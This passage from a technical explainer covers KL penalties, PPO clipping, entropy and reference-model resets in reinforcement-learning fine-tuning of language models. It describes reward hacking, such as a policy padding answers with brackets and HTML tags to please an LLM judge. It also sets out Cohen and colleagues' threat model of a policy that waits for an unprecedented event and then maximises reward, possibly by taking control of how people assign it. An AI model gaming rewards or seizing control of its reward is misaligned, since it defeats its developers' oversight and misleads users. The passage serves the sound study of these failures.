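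The KL penalty applies to an average over answers, so a small KL still permits large changes in the probability of rare answers. If a policy raises the probability of one answer from one in a million to 1%, the KL is only about 0.08 nats. This hardly matters if the answer is harmless, but if its true reward is −100, the average true reward falls by about one point. If the reward model rates that answer highly, training pushes the policy toward this change.

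### Heavy-tailed errors

The guarantee disappears if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential. The average of e^(λh) is then infinite for every λ. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty itself fails, not only the inequality. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed on the reference model's answers and has a finite average, then for any target reward and any positive KL limit, some policy exceeds the target and stays within the limit.

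Their proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high threshold t and raising the probability of a proxy reward above t to c/t, for some constant c, without changing the relative probabilities of answers on either side of t. Answers above the threshold then contribute at least c to the average reward. If c = 10 and the reference model's reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³, a heavy tail, then with t = 1,000 the policy raises a probability of one in a billion to 1%. Its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it raises a far smaller probability to 0.001%, and the divergence is 0.0003 nats. The average reward rises by about 15 points in both cases. If the reward instead exceeds x with probability e⁻ˣ, a light tail, a gain of about 10 points requires a divergence of roughly 10 nats at either threshold.

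If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy whose KL approaches zero has an average true reward no better than the reference model's, however high its proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. In the second case above, the answers that the policy has to make more likely would appear once in 10¹⁸ samples from the reference model.

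Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors and true quality are independent and light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's average true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens. To check for light tails in practice, they examined two openly available reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of random text and of text written by a chat model looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have increased a policy's KL divergence by about 13 nats and its average score by only about 0.02 points. Their search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and later reward models may behave differently.

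Light-tailed errors alone should not produce the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of true quality. In the three-answer example, the largest error falls on the worst answer, which does harm without a heavy tail. Errors can do harm even if they average zero at every level of quality. Suppose that true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and that the proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers but has large random errors for ordinary ones. Almost every answer with an extremely high proxy score is then an ordinary answer with a large positive error.

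A bounded reward, such as the 0-or-1 reward common in mathematics training, removes the problem of heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues caution that capping rewards can introduce a new error. For example, a trading program with a capped reward would get no extra reward for gains above the cap. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

### Replacing KL with chi-squared divergence

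Another response is to keep the penalty but measure distance differently. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proposes the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average of (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)² over the reference model's answers. KL grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared grows with the square of the ratio, so a chi-squared penalty is much larger when a policy makes a rare answer common. The heavy-tailed policy with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 50 million.

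Chi-squared also has a direct connection to reward errors. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the reference model's answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average size of the error on the policy's answers ≤ ε × √(1 + 2 × chi-squared divergence)

Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for differences between the rewards of two answers. The bound holds for errors of any shape, as long as ε is finite. A chi-squared penalty therefore discourages the policy from entering regions where the data give little assurance that the reward model is right.

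For the three-answer example, the optimum under this penalty is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × (1 + (r(y) − r̄)/β)

as long as no probability comes out negative, where r̄ is the reference model's average proxy reward, 0.32. The reward now raises a probability in a straight line instead of exponentially. At β = 1 the probabilities are 0.48, 0.49 and 0.04, so C gets 4% instead of the 12% it had under the KL penalty, and the average true reward is 0.41. With the best choice of β it reaches 0.72, compared with 0.32 under KL.

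The example favors chi-squared because the overrated answer is also the rare one. If the proxy had been right about C, the average reward at β = 1 would have been lower under chi-squared (0.60) than under KL (0.82). Chi-squared does not correct the reward model. Using it assumes that scores are less reliable for answers that were rarer in the data, which is reasonable when the comparisons come from the reference model.

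Huang and colleagues build this idea into DPO with a one-line change. Their method, χPO, replaces the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y) in the DPO loss with the ratio plus its logarithm. The extra term limits how much an answer's probability can grow. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the probability can grow by a factor of up to about 22,000 at the KL optimum, but only about 11 under the mixed penalty.

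They prove that with enough comparisons χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. They also show that on some problems DPO cannot do this with any β. The guarantee assumes that the network can represent the ideal policy, and the bound contains the factor e^(2R), where R is the largest possible reward. For R = 5 this factor is again about 22,000, so the theorem is better evidence that χPO's change to DPO helps than of how much it helps in practice.

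### When the reference model is itself an imitation

Both penalties measure distance from the reference model, on the assumption that its behaviour is acceptable. But the reference model only imitates people's writing. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that staying close to the imitation does not keep a policy close to the people being imitated.

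KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so a policy can be close to a reference model that is itself close to the people it imitates, and still be infinitely far from those people. Suppose the people never take a certain action, but the reference model, having seen limited data, gives it a probability of 0.1%. A policy that takes the action 10% of the time has a KL of only 0.37 nats from the reference model, but its KL from the people is infinite. SFT does not prevent this, because the forward KL it minimises barely increases when the model gives a little probability to something people would never do.

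The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. One can alter any hypothesis that fits the data so that the people behave as before until some unprecedented event E occurs, then maximise the reward from then on. The altered program needs extra code only to describe E, the reward and a search for a high-scoring plan. The two hypotheses make the same predictions until E happens, so no amount of past data can distinguish them.

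If the extra code is 100 bits long, the altered hypotheses keep at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the weight of the originals. That is enough to limit the KL from the imitator to about 100 bits, or 69 nats, over the whole remaining lifetime of a policy that waits for E and then maximises the reward. A penalty that allows tens of nats for each answer would not prevent such a policy. More training data help only by raising the complexity of the simplest events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows extremely slowly.

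The argument matters most if a near-maximal reward is dangerous, for example because a capable agent could best secure it by taking control of how people assign the reward. The argument also depends on the idealised imitator. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly, but they did fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning, using the base Mixtral-8x7B as the reference model. In unfamiliar situations, Mixtral did not assign very low probability to simple behaviours, and the trained policy exploited this. They describe the results as bad but not catastrophic, and add that the experiment does not test whether policies with near-maximal reward are simple to describe.

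Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference model instead of the measure of distance. An ordinary imitator that is unsure what a person would do spreads its probability over many actions, including some the person would never take. Their imitator would ask a person for help when it is unsure, so a policy held close to it could not take advantage of that uncertainty. They prove that this would avoid the problem in theory, but the ideal version is impossible to compute, and they had no practical approximation to test.

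## How clipping works in PPO

The other restraint, clipping, matters because training programs usually take several gradient steps on the same batch of answers.

### Reused samples and the probability ratio

Generating answers takes a large share of the computation in reward training, so it would be wasteful to discard a batch after one gradient step. A program can split the batch into parts and take a step on each, or go through the whole batch several times. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, generates 16 answers to each of 512 prompts, splits them into 16 parts, and takes a gradient step on each part. By the last step, the policy has changed 15 times since it generated the answers.

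The answers then come from the old policy, while training needs averages over the current one. Importance sampling corrects for this mismatch by weighting each sample by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose the old policy gives a right and a wrong answer equally often, and the current policy gives the right one 80% of the time. If the reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, the old samples have an average reward of 0.5. The ratio for the right answer is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and weighting by it gives 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, the current policy's average reward.

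PPO applies this correction to single tokens. It uses the probability ratio

ratioₜ = π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π_old(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

and, before any clipping, maximises the average of ratioₜ × Aₜ. This is an approximation. The ratio corrects for the choice of one token, but the current policy would also have written different text before that token. An exact correction would need the ratio for the whole answer, which varies too widely to be useful for long answers.

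### TRPO's trust region

How far can the policy move before the approximation becomes unreliable? Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, answered this for reinforcement learning in general. At the old policy, the weighted objective has the same value and the same gradient as the true expected reward. A small enough step that raises one therefore raises the other, but this doesn't say how small the step must be. They prove that

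true reward of the new policy ≥ weighted objective − C × KL_max(old || new)

where KL_max is the largest KL divergence between the two policies' next choices in any situation. The two sides are equal at the old policy. Any policy that raises the right-hand side is therefore a real improvement, and a program that maximises it again and again never makes the policy worse. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the guarantee also holds with the KL divergence in the other direction.

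The constant C makes the guarantee impractical. It equals 4A_max × γ/(1 − γ)², where A_max is the largest possible advantage and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. With A_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, C is about 40,000, so a divergence of 0.0001 nats carries a penalty of four points of reward. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the algorithm in the 2015 paper, therefore drops the penalty and maximises the weighted objective within a fixed KL limit. The policies inside this limit form the trust region. TRPO also limits the average divergence instead of the largest, which Schulman and colleagues found to work about as well. These changes give up the formal guarantee, but in tests on simulated robots and Atari games the policy still tended to improve steadily.

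Developers usually train language models without a discount factor, in which case the formula makes C infinite. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derive a bound for answers of up to T tokens in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the term to subtract is 2T(T − 1)D², where D is the largest total variation distance at any position, meaning the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. If T is 1,000 and D is only 0.1%, the term is about 2, as large as the range of rewards. They also prove a bound that uses the average distance and doesn't grow with the square of the length. Neither bound gives a practical width for the trust region, so developers choose it by experiment.

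### The clipped objective

TRPO is also awkward to run, because enforcing its limit requires information about the curvature of the KL divergence. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues looked for a similar effect using only ordinary gradient steps. For each token, PPO maximises

min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function leaves a ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε unchanged and moves any other ratio to the nearer limit. The table shows four cases with ε = 0.2.

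| Advantage | Ratio | Ratio × A | Clipped ratio × A | Smaller of the two | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | None |
| +2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Raises the token's probability |
| −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | None |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | Lowers the token's probability |

In the first and third rows, the smaller value is the clipped one. It doesn't change when the ratio changes slightly, so its gradient is zero. The gradient is therefore zero for a good token only when the ratio is above 1 + ε, and for a bad token only when it is below 1 − ε. In the other two rows, the token's probability has moved the wrong way. A good token can become less probable because all tokens share the network's weights, so an update meant for one token also changes the probabilities of others. PPO keeps the gradient in these cases, however far the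 ratio has moved, so training can correct this.

On the first gradient step after sampling, the current policy is still the old policy, so every ratio is 1, clipping has no effect, and the gradient equals the ordinary policy gradient. A program that takes only one step per batch therefore never clips.

In practice, the ratios can differ from 1 even before the first step. Large training systems generate answers with one program and calculate gradients with another, and small numerical differences between the two give the same token slightly different probabilities. Qi and colleagues show that this mismatch makes the ratios of rare tokens especially erratic.

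Schulman and colleagues tested the objective on seven simulated robot tasks. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping scored 0.76 with ε = 0.1, 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and 0.70 with ε = 0.3. The best version with a KL penalty against the old policy scored 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the score was −0.39, because on one task training left the policy much worse than random.

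### What clipping leaves unlimited

Clipping removes a token's contribution to the gradient, but it does not keep the token's ratio within the clipping range, because the contributions of other tokens can still push that ratio further. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier demonstration that clipping does not bound the KL divergence.

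Clipping also doesn't limit the total change across batches, because every ratio starts again from 1 when the program samples new answers. So the token in the earlier example could rise from 1% to about 95% without its ratio ever exceeding the limit.

The ratio is a poor measure of how much the policy has changed, even within one batch. If a token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.0001, its ratio is 10, far above the upper limit of 1.2 for ε = 0.2, although less than a hundredth of a percentage point has moved. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.808, just inside the lower limit of 0.8, although 19 percentage points have moved to other tokens. If the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, the second change produces a KL divergence from the old policy of about 0.18 nats, more than 2,000 times that of the first.

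Qi and colleagues connect the ratio to the trust region through the total variation distance, which equals half the average of |ratio − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy. PPO checks |ratio − 1| only for the sampled token, so in effect it estimates that average from a single observation. In a vocabulary with tens of thousands of tokens, most of them very improbable, that estimate is a poor measure of how far the whole distribution has moved.

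### Limiting the probability that moves

Divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), the proposed remedy, keeps PPO's rule of blocking an update only if the token's probability has already moved in the direction the update would push it. But it applies the threshold to an estimate of the divergence between the two distributions instead of the probability ratio. The simplest estimate is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, which takes almost no computation. A more detailed version that also tracks the 20 most probable tokens gave similar results.

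Qi and colleagues first tested stability on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. They chose 1,460 mathematics problems that the model could already solve at least sometimes, so a stable algorithm should approach 100% accuracy on them. DPPO came close to that level. Policy-gradient training with importance weights but no limit eventually collapsed, despite a very low learning rate. So did a version of PPO that measured its ratios against recalculated probabilities instead of the ones the generating program had used to sample the answers.

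They then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent the collapse, and found it was enough to skip updates that pushed down a bad token whose probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more. Such updates made up at most 0.5% of the total. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose. Qi and colleagues suggest that strongly penalising a token the model considers probable damages what the model has learned. However, a fall of 0.5 always implies a ratio of 0.5 or less, so ordinary clipping against the same probabilities would also block these updates. The experiment is good evidence that training needs a limit, but it doesn't show that the ratio is the wrong quantity to limit.

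Qi and colleagues found better evidence against clipping by the ratio when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They removed clipping only for tokens that the old policy gave a probability below 10%, and the model learned substantially faster. In larger runs on mathematics problems, with Qwen3 models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with *DAPO*'s clipping limits and finished with higher scores on AIME. Some of the runs with the older methods collapsed.

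DPPO also raised the reward faster than GRPO in two RLHF experiments with a learned reward model, one on Gemma-2-9B-It and one on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. A higher proxy reward could be a sign of over-optimisation. However, the Qwen model trained with DPPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the answers. This result makes pure over-optimisation less likely, but we can't tell from it how much of DPPO's lead in reward reflects better answers.

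### How often clipping acts

In early RLHF, clipping seems to have made little difference. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) found in *Back to Basics* that PPO clipped the loss less than 5% of the time on average across all their data sets and models. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness with clipping switched off for both the policy and the network that predicts rewards, and the reward rose much as it did with clipping.

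Ahmadian and colleagues' explanation is that RLHF starts from a policy that is already good, whereas noisy gradients can cause destructive updates in a policy that starts out random. A pretrained language model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, and in these runs it changed slowly between batches. They then replaced PPO with REINFORCE, which won more often in every comparison. Because this also removed other parts of PPO, the higher win rates don't show the effect of removing clipping alone.

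The result depends on how often training reuses its samples. Çağatan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems with GRPO, going through each batch up to 16 times. Training became unstable at about eight passes and collapsed by 16 in most configurations, even though GRPO uses clipping. Splitting a batch into up to eight parts did not cause a collapse by itself, but it could when combined with four passes. Clipping is thus unimportant when the policy stays close to the one that generated the answers, but may be insufficient when training reuses those answers many times.

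### A penalty in place of the cut-off

Once a ratio passes its limit, PPO stops pushing the token further but does nothing to bring it back. Clipping-free policy optimisation (CFPO), the method that Çağatan and colleagues propose, adds a force in the opposite direction. It takes its formula from *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) and maximises

ratio × A − |A|/(2ε) × (ratio − 1)²

With A = 1 and ε = 0.2, the slope of this expression is 1 at a ratio of 1, 0.5 at 1.1, zero at 1.2 and −0.5 at 1.3. Under PPO the slope is 1 up to 1.2 and zero beyond it. CFPO therefore pushes the ratio up less strongly as it approaches 1.2, and pushes it back down once it passes 1.2. The two slopes are the same at a ratio of 1, so CFPO and GRPO are identical if training takes one step per batch.

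In the mathematics experiments, CFPO raised the reward more slowly than GRPO but reached similar levels and stayed stable for longer. It still broke down at 16 passes in the smallest and largest base models. Accuracy was about the same on most tests, but the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter base models did worse on GSM8K with CFPO, apparently because they more often left answers unfinished or wrote in the wrong language.

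Çağatan and colleagues also ran RLHF on an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, changing only the objective. On AlpacaEval, the clipped version had the higher raw win rate, 18.2% against 17.1% for CFPO. After correction for length, CFPO had the higher rate, 11.3% against 7.3%. The clipped version seems to have gained much of its reward by writing longer answers. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, the score fell from 59.6 after SFT to 47.0 with clipping, but only to 55.6 with CFPO.

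CFPO may have avoided this by optimising less, since Çağatan and colleagues used the same default settings for both methods and CFPO makes more conservative changes to the policy. A comparison at equal reward or equal KL divergence from the starting model would show whether the shape of the penalty also matters. CFPO still measures change by the ratio, so it restrains rare tokens as tightly as PPO does. If a good token starts at a probability of 0.00001, CFPO's objective peaks at 0.000012.

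### Clipping and entropy

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads probability across its choices. For the next token, it is −Σ p × log p, where p is the probability of each possible token. Two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have an entropy of 0.69 nats, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. Reward training tends to lower entropy. If entropy falls too far, the policy writes nearly the same answer every time, which leaves nothing new to reinforce.

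*DAPO* attributes part of this collapse to the upper clipping limit. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient vanishes. A token at 0.9 could rise to 1.08, which is above the maximum probability of 1, so clipping never stops it from rising. In *DAPO*'s runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. *DAPO* therefore raises the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. A token at 0.01 then needs at least 16 rounds to reach 0.5, instead of 22.

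The change kept entropy higher but accounted for little of the recipe's improvement. *DAPO* adds its techniques to GRPO one at a time and reports the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

| Training recipe | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| Ignoring answers cut off for length | 36 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Gradual penalty for very long answers | 41 |
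| Equal weight for every token | 42 |
| Leaving out prompts with all answers right or all wrong | 50 |

Two points on a 30-problem test is about half a problem, which could easily be variation between training runs. The order of the additions may also matter. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which adopts the separate limits for longer training, likewise reports that they help preserve entropy.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains how each limit affects entropy. Suppose one token has a probability of 95% and several alternatives share the rest. The leading token's probability cannot rise by a fifth, because it would exceed 100%, so the upper limit acts only on the alternatives. It lowers entropy by blocking further increases in their probability. The lower limit also acts mostly on the alternatives, since the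 leading token seldom loses a fifth of its probability in one round. It raises entropy by blocking further decreases in the alternatives' probability.

The proof covers a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every token in every context, and it requires one token to have most of the probability. Language models often meet that condition. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the most likely token had a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions before training and at 92% of positions after 360 steps.

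Random rewards make the effect of clipping easy to isolate. If rewards are unrelated to the answers, the updates that raise and lower a token's probability cancel on average, and without clipping the entropy should have no tendency to rise or fall. Park and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on random rewards with clipping, and entropy fell in all of them. With both clipping limits at 20%, the upper one had the stronger effect. In a model with random weights, which gives all tokens similar probabilities, entropy stayed roughly constant, as the explanation predicts.

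They also tested the two limits directly with real rewards. After one ordinary update, they made four identical copies of a model and gave each a second update with neither limit, only the upper, only the lower, or both. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006, whether or not the other was active.

Removing the upper limit widened the range of problems a model could solve. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as percentages, averaged over four mathematics tests and three training runs.

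| Clipping | Accuracy of single attempts | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 20% | 38.0 | 53.5 |
| No lower limit | 35.6 | 50.2 |
| No upper limit | 38.2 | 58.5 |

The pass@32 averages had standard deviations of about 3 to 5 points between runs, so the gain from removing the upper limit is suggestive and the loss from removing the lower one could be chance. Some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found after RL may therefore come from clipping rather than from rewarding correct answers. Clipping can't explain all of it, because with real rewards entropy fell even without the upper limit, since training also suppresses wrong answers.

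When Qi and colleagues removed only the upper limit for tokens with probability below 10%, entropy stayed high but learning hardly sped up. Removing only the lower limit made early learning much faster, but then entropy collapsed and performance dropped. Removing both worked best. *DAPO* keeps the lower limit to stop rare tokens from disappearing. The entropy collapse supports that concern, but the faster early learning suggests that training is efficient largely because it quickly discards bad alternatives.

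### Whole-answer ratios and capped weights

Two other methods from 2025 keep the ratio but use it differently. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), by Zheng and colleagues, gives each answer a single ratio, the geometric mean of its tokens' ratios, and clips the answer as a whole. If every token has become 1% more probable, the mean is 1.01 however long the answer is. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, one rare token with a ratio of 100 raises the mean by less than half a percent. GSPO is therefore less sensitive to noise in single tokens, but the averaging can also hide a large change at one position.

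CISPO, from the company MiniMax, caps the weight of a token's gradient instead of setting the gradient to zero, so rare but useful tokens keep contributing. If the cap is 2 and the ratio is 10, the token's update has a weight of 2. But CISPO has no trust region, because updates continue in the same direction no matter how far the policy has moved. In Qi and colleagues' stability test, it collapsed earlier than the same method without a cap. They suspect that the cap mainly weakens the updates of rare tokens, whose ratios vary most. However, Qi and colleagues developed a competing method, and the test was designed to expose instability.

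### Two KL penalties in one objective

The limit on each round can also take the form of a KL penalty, as in the version of PPO that scored 0.74 on the robot tasks. There, Schulman and colleagues doubled the strength of the penalty whenever the divergence from the old policy exceeded 1.5 times a target, and halved it whenever the divergence fell below the target divided by 1.5. Writing both restraints as KL penalties makes it possible to compare their effects directly. Let β be the strength of the penalty against the reference model and α the strength of a penalty against the old policy. For a single prompt, each round then maximises

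E over y from π [ r(y) ] − β × KL(π || π_ref) − α × KL(π || π_old)

The same steps that gave the optimum for one penalty now give

π_new(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(α+β)) × π_old(y)^(α/(α+β)) × e^(r(y)/(α+β))

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled to sum to one. Training comes to rest when the new policy equals the old one. Setting them equal and solving gives π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β), rescaled, which is the optimum for the KL penalty alone. The strength α has dropped out. With exact optimisation, the penalty against the old policy affects only how fast the policy moves, while the penalty against the reference model determines where it ends up.

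In the earlier example with three answers, the reference model gave C a probability of 1%, and the optimum at β = 1 gave it 12%. With β = 1 and α = 3, C reaches about 10% after ten rounds and then approaches 12%. If β is 0 instead, C reaches 96% after ten rounds and keeps rising towards 100%.

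## Training with a moving reference model or with no KL penalty

In theory, a policy trained with no KL penalty (β = 0) keeps changing until it gives only the highest-scoring answers. Many developers of reasoning models have nevertheless set β to zero since 2025. Others keep the penalty but replace the reference model during training, so the policy can move further from its starting point.

### Why reasoning recipes drop the penalty

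The KL penalty mainly guards against errors in a learned reward model, and most reasoning recipes don't use such a model. *DAPO* gives a reward of 1 for a final answer equivalent to the correct one and −1 for anything else, so a policy can't raise its reward by sounding more confident. *DAPO* avoids reward models because of reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores through behaviour the developers did not intend.

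*DAPO* also argues that RLHF is meant to change a model's behaviour without moving it far from its starting point, but that a model learning to write long reasoning can diverge a great deal, so this restriction is unnecessary. The length of the reasoning alone makes it hard to reuse values of β from RLHF. At β = 0.1, a 24-token text that diverges by 0.25 nats per token has a total KL of 6 nats and a penalty of 0.6 points. An 8,000-token solution with the same divergence per token has a penalty of 200 points if the penalty is summed over tokens.

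A policy can get many more answers right while diverging only slightly from the reference model. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time. A policy that gives only the reference model's correct solutions, in the same proportions, is always right, and its KL from the reference model is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. But a network can't select correct solutions problem by problem. It learns general habits, such as checking its work, that change the text of nearly every solution. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a KL penalty hinders this learning.

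The reference model also takes up memory. In 16-bit precision, the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model occupy 64 GB. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a recipe for science and mathematics problems, has no KL penalty because the policy and the reference model did not both fit on its two GPUs. The reference model adds relatively little time, since it only has to process text that the policy has already written. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that in their mathematics runs, generating answers took 7.4 seconds on average and updating the policy took 0.06 seconds.

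### Testing the removal

None of *DAPO*'s published comparisons isolates the effect of removing the penalty. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with PPO and no prior SFT, using a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. With the 7-billion-parameter model, they compared training with no penalty, with a penalty in the reward, and with a penalty in the loss. The model trained without a penalty had the highest average score on MATH500, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, and its answers grew longest. A Llama 3.1 model already fine-tuned with SFT on reasoning data also did best without a penalty in the loss.

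Hu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model, also trained without a KL penalty, scored 48.1% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's model from the same base scored 47.0% after ten times as many training steps. Hu and colleagues' model also improved on its base in multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, rising from 83.3% to 84.9% on MMLU and from 55.1% to 74.4% on MMLU-Pro. The penalty was unnecessary in these runs. A much weaker one might have done no harm either, but Hu and colleagues also count the tuning it requires as a drawback.

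### Rewards that can still be gamed

Ackermann and colleagues show how much the case for a KL penalty depends on how the reward is computed. They trained each of two Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models on GSM8K twice, once with a program checking the answers and once with a language model judging them. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, saw the correct answer and rated each solution from 1 to 5. The table gives true accuracy on the test set, in per cent. Gradient regularisation is their proposed alternative to the KL penalty.

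| Reward and size of policy | Starting model | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Program, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With the program, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy and made almost no difference to the larger model's. With the judge, it prevented the larger model from collapsing. Without any restraint, the smaller model raised the judge's scores by adding unnecessary brackets and HTML tags. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune β for these runs, so a different value might have improved the results with the penalty.

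The program's reward gave up to 2 points for a correct answer but up to 3 for formatting, and without regularisation the smaller model focused on formatting at the expense of accuracy. A better reward can avoid this without a reference model. Hu and colleagues reward only correctness, and *Aryabhata 2* multiplies the accuracy score by the format score, so a neatly formatted wrong answer earns nothing.

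A correctness reward also doesn't depend on how the reasoning reads, as long as the grading program can find the final answer. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that a policy trained without a KL penalty may drift into incoherent or irrelevant text. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a recipe for a model of catalytic materials, keeps the penalty to prevent degraded language, format changes and reward hacking.

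Stability is another reason to keep a KL penalty, but some of the evidence concerns a different kind of penalty. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed without a KL term when rewards were rare and came only at the end. That term measured divergence from the policy that had generated the batch, and the models started from random weights. The result shows that reusing samples without constraining the policy enough is dangerous, but it doesn't show that moving far from a pretrained model is.

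### What recent recipes use

According to Ackermann and colleagues, the 2025 reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 describe training without a KL penalty, while the report on Kimi K2 describes training with one.

Recipes from 2026 differ in how they use the KL penalty. *TACLer*, which trains models to reason more briefly, removes it and cites *Open-Reasoner-Zero* as evidence that this does not affect stability. *DeepTool*, which trains models to use tools while reasoning, includes a KL term in its objective but sets the coefficient to zero, so readers need to check the coefficient as well as the formula to tell whether a recipe uses the penalty. *ReviewGuard*, which trains a model to assist with peer review, keeps a frozen reference model with a coefficient of 0.1 to prevent over-optimisation. *Target Policy Optimization* uses a coefficient of 0.001 when it trains a language model on GSM8K. These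 are research projects with modest computing budgets, so they provide little evidence of how the largest developers train their models in 2026.

### Replacing the reference model

ProRL, Nvidia's recipe for prolonged training, keeps the KL penalty but periodically makes the current policy the new reference model. Ackermann and colleagues explain that it does this because, after enough steps, the penalty outweighs the reward and holds the policy back.

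*Scaling Up RL*, a separate Nvidia report on the same approach, explains why its recipe keeps the KL penalty. The arguments for removing it often concern base models that have not gone through SFT. Nvidia started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, which could already write coherent reasoning and so had more ability to lose in training. Nvidia found that even a very small penalty, with β = 0.0001, helped keep training stable and prevent entropy from collapsing.

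At a reset, they copied a recent version of the policy into the reference model and cleared the optimiser's stored averages of past gradients. They trained in eight consecutive runs on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Near the end of the first run, training became unstable and validation scores fell. After a reset with otherwise unchanged settings, scores rose again. The third run ended when answers suddenly grew longer because the model repeated itself and failed to stop. In the next two runs, they penalised answers that did not end properly. In later runs, they changed the number of samples per prompt and the maximum length.

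Over the whole process, single-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These gains can't be credited to the resets alone, because the data, the reward and other settings also changed. The recovery after the first run is better evidence that resets help, but that reset changed both the reference model and the optimiser's state, and either change could have contributed.

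### What a reset does in theory

The formula for the optimum shows how resets add up. With a fixed β, the first stage ends at

π₁(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

If π₁ becomes the reference model for the second stage, the reward multiplies the probabilities again. After n stages,

πₙ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^(n × r(y)/β)

The result after n stages is the optimum of a single stage with the original reference model and a penalty of strength β/n. In the earlier three-answer example, one stage at β = 2 raises the probability of the overrated answer C from 1% to 4%. A second stage raises it to 12%, the same as one stage at β = 1, and two more raise it to 59%.

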